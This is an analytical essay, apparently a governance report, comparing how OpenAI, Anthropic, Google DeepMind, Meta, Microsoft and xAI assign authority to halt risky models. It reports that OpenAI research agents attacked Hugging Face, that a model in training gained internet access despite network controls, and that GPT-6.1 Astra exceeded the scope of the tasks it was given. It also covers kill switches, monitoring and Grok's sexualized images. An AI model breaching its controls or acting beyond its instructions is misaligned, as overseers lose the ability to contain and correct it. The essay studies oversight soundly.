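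CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta's claim that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously. Both can be right, since a problem that all developers share may still be worse at a company that ignores early signs of it. The table above is some evidence that OpenAI ignored early signs, but weaker evidence that growth was the motive, because the responders in June may have misjudged the danger without considering growth.

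### Astra and the rule about halting

The Critical threshold had its first real test on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the *Preparedness Framework* required. The rule for Critical models was to halt development, but OpenAI halted only part of it. Training and tests that met stricter security controls continued, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused.

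The better defense of OpenAI is that its framework required a halt only until the company had specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI described stricter controls within days. It is a weak defense to say that OpenAI had failed to rule out the Critical level but hadn't shown that Astra had reached it, because the company's stated practice is to treat a model as over a threshold when it can't rule that out.

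Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI made up these controls when it needed them, although it had promised to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. The objection seems right, because a company that writes the standard in the same month it wants to resume training will be tempted to write one it can already meet. But a complete halt would also have stopped the tests that might show whether Astra was dangerous, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the secure environments first. OpenAI seems to have followed the purpose of its rule better than the wording.

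The largest training run started again on 28 August, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra in September. The company hasn't said publicly who judged the new controls sufficient. Under the framework, the SAG was supposed to assess them and the leadership was supposed to make the final decision.

Some safety decisions about a model are made long before its release review. Not For Private Gain mentions a rumor that Astra uses a technique that makes it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If the rumor is true, someone accepted that tradeoff when designing the model. A committee that first saw Astra at its release review could have refused to release it, but by then OpenAI would have spent months of work and a great deal of computing power on the design.

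### An eleven-day stop and a model held back

On 20 September a research model in training got limited access to the internet despite OpenAI's new network controls. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The company had become much more willing to stop work than it was in June, when staff traced suspicious activity to an evaluation but saw no need to stop even that one evaluation.

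Eight days later OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its flagship model. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the problem was that the model didn't stay within the scope of the tasks people gave it.

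The reason goes beyond OpenAI's published thresholds, which mostly measure what a model can do, such as hack a hardened network or help make a weapon. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because it tended to exceed its instructions. OpenAI has no published rule about how often a model may do this, so somebody had to decide that it happened too often. Jain said that the company has "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for models it ships to users.

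The decision was awkwardly timed, since OpenAI's annual developer conference began the next day. Otherwise, OpenAI gave up fairly little. It had unveiled GPT-6 Astra only weeks before and had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the previous week, so customers had plenty to buy. The leadership also had reasons to be careful, since California had opened its investigation that month and Altman had just endorsed a call from Anthropic executives for developers to slow down.

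We therefore can't learn much about the SAG or the SSC from the hold. In the Larkfield example, the power to stop a launch changed the result only when the safety group wanted to wait and the chief executive didn't. If Jain's staff, the SAG and Altman all thought that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't ready, OpenAI would have held it back under any arrangement. If Altman wanted to launch and the SSC refused, the hold would be the strongest evidence so far that a central safety body can stop a frontier AI developer. The public announcement would look the same in either case, but the written record that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would show which one happened.

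The August pauses and the eleven-day stop have the same problem. They show that OpenAI can stop expensive work, which is more than many critics expected, but the two delays Kolter described are still the only stops publicly linked to one of its central safety bodies.

### A review at each stage

In November OpenAI set out a fuller process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use inside the company, and another before it goes to customers. The first review fills a serious gap, because employees can let an internal model work with their code, their Slack messages and the company's systems, so it could do a lot of damage before a launch review begins.

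OpenAI also asks for a "safety case", an argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for its next step. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, and they must wait if their evidence is thin. Without a safety case, a worried evaluator would have to show that the model is dangerous. OpenAI accepts that the process will slow down releases.

The SAG's role is less clear. Decisions about moving a model forward "may be reviewed" with the group, and the SSC oversees the process. Making review optional could be reasonable, since the SAG would be overloaded if it had to study every small update. But if the team that wants to proceed chooses which decisions the SAG sees, it can avoid review by describing its model as a minor change. OpenAI could prevent this by letting the SAG review any decision it chooses, or by listing cases that it must review, such as a new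 flagship model or a model that has recently got around a security control.

The reviews also wouldn't have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents were still at the research stage. At that stage, OpenAI relies on isolated environments, monitoring and a system called Control Room, which can cut off a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Control Room is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't have to build their own off switches. Such a fast cutoff would help a lot against an agent moving quickly through a network, but in the Hugging Face case OpenAI lost most of its time before anyone gave the order.

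### A committee with little help

The SSC needs people who can tell it when an order is necessary. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had their own staff. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to work on giving away money, and by September it had no chief executive.

If four directors each gave the committee ten hours a month, they would have 240 hours in six months. Looking into 80 incidents would then leave them three hours for each and no time to read about new models, so they would have to rely on summaries from the company's managers. One or two full-time investigators with access to OpenAI's systems would probably help the committee more than any new legal power.

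The SSC gained some expertise when OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models from human feedback and once led alignment research at the company. Someone with his background can notice when a safety case skips over a hard problem, which a director with a background in banking might miss. But he still has to learn that the problem exists, and his expertise does not replace staff who can investigate.

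The committee is also not fully independent. In September, all of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter were also directors of the corporation it is supposed to control. OpenAI had agreed that by late October 2026 a second director would serve only the nonprofit, but it had not named one when Not For Private Gain published its assessment. By the assessment's count, six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The two newest directors run Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers.

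A director who sits on both boards spends part of her time trying to make the corporation succeed, and would then have to vote to delay its most important product. These ties don't prove that a director would put business first, and someone whose bank uses OpenAI's models might be especially keen for them to be safe.

When asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff who worked on AI safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, answered that the corporation "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain presents this as a worrying sign of how OpenAI's leaders see the nonprofit's job. It is thin evidence, since Taylor was replying to a question about researchers, and overseeing safety is different from researching it. Still, he did not mention safety oversight, the function that makes the nonprofit important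 to this dispute.

OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require it to publish an annual report on its mission. The company's critics want the report to cover when the SSC has used its powers, what staff it has, and how it learned about the incidents of 2026. They also want to know whether the committee would keep its contractual rights if OpenAI sold shares to the public, which the company's finance chief expects to happen by 2027. California has named the nonprofit as a defendant alongside the corporation, so the directors may have to explain in court what they knew about the agents and when.

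## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI divide safety authority

OpenAI is unusual in having a committee outside management that can halt a release on its own. At the five companies below, managers ordinarily make that decision, where the published rules specify who decides. Anthropic and Google DeepMind revised their rules in 2026. The entries for Meta and Microsoft come from frameworks they published in February 2025, and the entry for xAI comes from one it published in August 2025.

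| Company | Who assesses risk | Who decides | Who else could stop a release | Line to the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff specialists | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in one special case | The two deciders inform the board and the Trust; the policy doesn't name the officer's own boss |
| Google DeepMind | Internal experts, with outside ones as needed | The Launch Review forum | Nobody named | "Escalation procedures", not described |
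| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers from other fields | A leadership team | Nobody named | Senior management |
| Microsoft | The teams developing the model, with expert reviewers | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Nobody named | Internal audit and the board oversee the process |
| xAI | "Risk owners" whom it intended to appoint | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nothing specified |

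### Two signatures at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, staff specialists write a report every three to six months on the risks of the company's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the report is good enough and whether any plans to train or release models can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report, the decision and the colleagues' criticism afterwards. The Trust is a body of outsiders with no financial interest in Anthropic, designed to eventually elect most of the company's directors.

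The RSO also interprets the policy, reviews major contracts, and monitors whether safety work gets enough resources. The policy doesn't cover what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. If both must approve, each has a veto, but the officer's is much weaker if the chief executive can appoint a new officer. The current RSO is Sam McCandlish, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). As a cofounder, McCandlish is probably harder to push aside than a hired risk officer. He probably also owns a lot of shares, which bank regulators would dislike in a risk officer.

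The special case in the table applies when Anthropic's main reason for releasing a risky model is that rivals already sell equally dangerous ones, so its own release adds little risk. The board and the Trust must then approve the risk report themselves. This extra requirement seems sensible, because a company in a race can use that argument for almost any release. But the people who write and approve the report also have a lot of influence over whether the argument seems to play "a major role" in it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the reports also let Anthropic signal that the whole industry's risk is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

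Anthropic doesn't publish a risk report with every release, but it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it starts using a significantly riskier model internally, it has 30 days after recognizing the risk to publish one. Staff could therefore use the model for weeks before anyone outside the company learns about the risk.

Some of the better provisions concern information. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk report, so an engineer who knows that a claim in it is wrong has a chance to see it. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously to someone other than the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, one of the people who can receive it must be a board member. In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) history of the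 policy. This should make the trustees less dependent on briefings from the people they are supposed to check.

### METR's test of Anthropic's own estimate

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company counts it as crossed if it observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the rate is a stricter test than it sounds because progress compounds. If a normal year makes training effectively 9 times larger, through more computing power and better algorithms, a year at double speed makes it 9 × 9, or 81, times larger.

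In August 2026, the public version of Anthropic's risk report put the speedup at "not yet" a factor of 2. Brinsa recounts that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

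METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR also made its own estimate after spending 11 weeks studying staff surveys, training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 people. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the METR team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought, based on her colleagues' report,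 that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

Because the range is so wide, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little, and honest people could have put the July models on either side of the line. The more serious problem is that the public version sounded more certain than the private one. Anthropic's assessors had admitted the doubt, and under the policy the board, the Trust and at least 200 employees could read about it. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic failed to tell the public about the risk than that it failed to assess it.

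Once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, it must commission a full outside review of any risk report that it redacts heavily. If it also has a clear lead over its competitors, it must delay development until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. But Anthropic itself decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, so an estimate that is too low can delay the outside review that would have exposed the error.

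The rule did little harm in this case because Anthropic had invited METR in anyway. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

METR could reach its own conclusions, but Anthropic controlled which evidence readers saw and redacted most of what METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons may be sincere, but outsiders can't tell how much of the redactions each one explains.

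METR also depends on Anthropic for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on the company because of this dependence. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. This should help METR find problems but gives it no power to stop anything.

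The rest of Anthropic's record is mixed. METR's review in May found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was produced under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though the company redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report also disclosed that a classifier meant to help prevent chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the gap, which also shows that a developer can have a named officer, a board and a trust while an important safeguard isn't fully working.

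### Google DeepMind's unnamed "governance function"

Google DeepMind has more safety councils than Anthropic, but what they can stop is less clear. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams involved. Its chairs are Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. Shane Legg, a cofounder, leads a second council, which covers the safety of artificial general intelligence.

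Google (2026) assigns release approval to Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, not to either council. It also describes an AGI Futures Council made up of Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. This council could give the directors a view of safety problems that doesn't depend on a single executive, although managers sit on it too.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff must test before a release whether a model has reached a critical capability level, such as being able to give substantial help with a severe cyberattack. If it has, they write a safety case, and the company may release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. The framework never identifies this function. Its governance section is one short paragraph that says responsibilities are clearly defined but doesn't define them. The newsletter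 article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section "thin".

The Launch Review forum can probably halt a deployment, at least for ordinary releases, but this is an inference. The Future of Life Institute couldn't determine who has that authority either. A worried engineer might know from the company's internal rules, but a regulator or a journalist would not know whom to ask.

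When Google DeepMind's reviewers judge whether a release adds much danger, they may consider whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's staff can make the same argument, but doing so sends the decision up to the board and the Trust, a step that Google DeepMind's framework does not include.

The framework also only partly covers internal use. For models that could help attackers, the review of safeguards against misuse applies only to outside releases, because the company considers background checks and access controls enough for its own staff. For models that might speed up AI research dangerously or escape human control, "high-risk" internal uses also need approval. This requirement would have covered some of what went wrong at OpenAI in 2026 if someone had classified the tests as high-risk before they began.

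### What Microsoft and Meta did with their ethics teams

Microsoft and Meta each broke up a central team in 2023 and moved much of its work into product groups, as OpenAI did with Superalignment a year later.

Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off the last members of its Ethics and Society team, which had helped designers apply the company's principles to products. The team had about 30 members in 2020 and seven after a reorganization in October 2022. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team then that its work was moving into the product groups, and that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

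The first reason is almost exactly Ball's argument, and the second is what his critics fear lies behind it, though both can be true. Microsoft didn't abandon central oversight, since it kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules. But employees told Platformer that the Ethics and Society team had shown product teams how to apply those rules, and a company can lose that help even when its central rules and engineers are good.

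Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, as The Information first reported. Most members went to the group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in responsible AI and that those who moved would continue to support the work across the company. Business Insider had reported earlier that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other groups before carrying out its projects. If so, the team had only weak advisory authority, and Meta may have lost less by splitting it up than the headlines suggested.

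Both teams worked mainly on problems such as unfair treatment of different groups of users. Neither was the kind of frontier safety team that tests whether a model can help build a weapon, so these cases are weak evidence about how a company should organize those tests.

Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, the executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to deploy a model after receiving the test results and a recommendation. The company would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Internal auditors and the board oversee the process, so on paper Microsoft comes closer than the others to the three lines of defence, although its second line only makes recommendations, as at a bank.

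Under Meta's 2025 framework, a leadership team could approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Meta also promised to stop developing a model if its risk was critical and could not be reduced, but it is among the companies that later weakened or dropped such pledges.

Central approval has also failed at Meta. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots allowed romantic conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, along with the company's chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples mistaken and removed them. Because the reviewers had approved the rule itself, the case is a weaker argument for stronger central review than if product engineers had overlooked a rule. Each reviewer may have assumed that someone in another department had read the passage about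 children closely.

### xAI and the Grok images

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the scale is not in much doubt.

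Elon Musk first warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. xAI then limited image generation on X to paying users. On 14 January 2026, X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothes. Musk said the same day that he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. Regulators in several countries still opened investigations.

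xAI could have foreseen this danger without a safety researcher, since "nudification" apps had existed for years and an afternoon of testing would have exposed the problem. It could also have added its January safeguard in December. So either nobody tested the feature properly, or somebody did and the company released it anyway.

The second explanation gained some support in February. Former employees told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI, and one said that Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as censorship. CNN had reported in January that three people who worked on safety, including the head of product safety, had left in the weeks before the scandal. These sources may have had grievances, and most were anonymous. Musk responded that safety was everyone's job at his companies.

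xAI's own framework, from August 2025, offers little evidence of this. The company wrote that it "intended" to designate risk owners for areas such as weapons and loss of control. It also set some numerical limits. For example, it would deploy a model only if the model gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. A limit that loose would stop very little, and the framework named nobody who would apply it.

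The xAI case is a poor test of making safety everyone's responsibility, though it is often cited against the idea. There is no sign that xAI engineers who disliked the image feature could halt it, the way a Toyota worker can stop the production line by pulling a cord. If the former employees are right about what Musk wanted, he would probably also have overruled a separate safety department that reported to him, and only a body he could not overrule would have changed the result.

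### Do Tesla and SpaceX really have no safety teams?

Musk supported his answer by claiming that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams, and published records contradict him.

In 2018, Tesla's website carried a post about factory safety by Laurie Shelby, the company's vice president of environmental, health and safety. This disproves Musk's claim as he worded it. But Shelby's team protected factory workers, while Musk was boasting about how well the cars protect their occupants. He could fairly reply that Tesla's design engineers are responsible for occupant safety.

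The contradiction is clearer for SpaceX. NASA's announcements of press briefings before crewed flights have repeatedly listed William Gerstenmaier, who previously ran NASA's human spaceflight program, as SpaceX's vice president for build and flight reliability. Checking whether a rocket is fit to carry people is safety work, even if SpaceX prefers the word "reliability", and a senior executive with his own title leads it.

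Both companies also answer to government agencies that can stop them. NASA had to certify SpaceX's Dragon capsule before regular flights with its astronauts, and takes part in a formal readiness review before each flight. A SpaceX engineer who takes responsibility for safety therefore knows that NASA will check the work. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded SpaceX's Starship rocket after it exploded in April 2023, and required 63 corrective actions. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to change their driver-assistance software, after an investigation by the US road safety regulator.

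SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and by July Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) were calling the AI business SpaceXAI in *AISN #77*. The combined company needs a government license to launch a rocket, but its AI business needed no comparable license or outside inspection before it let Grok edit photographs.

### How the Safety Index grades the companies

The December 2025 edition of the *AI Safety Index* grades companies in six areas, including governance and accountability. Staff at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, collected evidence on 35 indicators across these areas from public documents and a voluntary company questionnaire. Eight outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

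| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Meta | D |

The institute also gave Z.ai and DeepSeek a D and Alibaba a D−, and left out Microsoft.

The order is plausible and matches how clearly the five companies in the table explain who makes their decisions, perhaps partly because the index gives credit for explanation. In the July 2025 edition, for example, OpenAI got credit for being the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Publishing a policy lets employees and journalists hold a company to it, but it doesn't show that a worried engineer could use it safely.

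The grades also predate some of the most useful evidence. OpenAI shared the top grade, a C+, and within eight months its agents had broken into Hugging Face. This doesn't prove the experts wrong, because a C+ is a weak grade and they were comparing companies, not predicting accidents. But it suggests that a one-grade difference is not a reliable measure of danger.

### Why structure can't explain the differences

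Differences in the companies' records can't be confidently attributed to their organization charts. Anthropic has a named officer and a trust, and has had no scandal like the one over Grok at xAI, which named no officer. But the two companies also differ in almost every other way.

The companies' leaders differ on how fast to move. Elon Musk told xAI's staff in February 2026 that velocity mattered most, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called in September for the industry to slow down. As with the careful banks, a cautious chief executive may create a strong safety office but may also behave well without one. With only five or six AI developers to compare, no statistical method can separate the effect of the office from that of the person who set it up.

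Competition can change what a company does while its structure stays the same. Anthropic had an RSO, a board and the Trust both before and after it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under the old policy, it promised to keep its own risks at an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It no longer makes that promise unconditionally, on the ground that the least careful developers would set the pace if the careful ones paused. Other developers seem to feel the same pressure, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all supported Amodei's call to slow down together, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

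Differences in disclosure may distort the comparison most. Suppose two companies each have 40 serious incidents in a year. The first has good monitoring, notices 30 of them and publishes 20. The second notices 10 and publishes 5. Outsiders would conclude that the first company is four times as dangerous, although the two are equally dangerous. Outsiders know about Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap because Anthropic published it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which agreed to take part in its study of AI agents running out of control inside companies. Microsoft and xAI did not take part, so the study can't show whether their agents behave better or worse.

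The products also differ in how visible their failures are. Grok posts its images on a public social network, where millions of people can see a failure within minutes. The public may never hear about a bad answer that a Microsoft model gives inside a customer's private spreadsheet.

Comparing a company with itself before and after a change would remove some of these differences. Microsoft and Meta could each be compared this way, but each broke up its team during the rush to release generative AI. Any later rise in problems could have come from the new products, and neither company published a count that would let anyone check.
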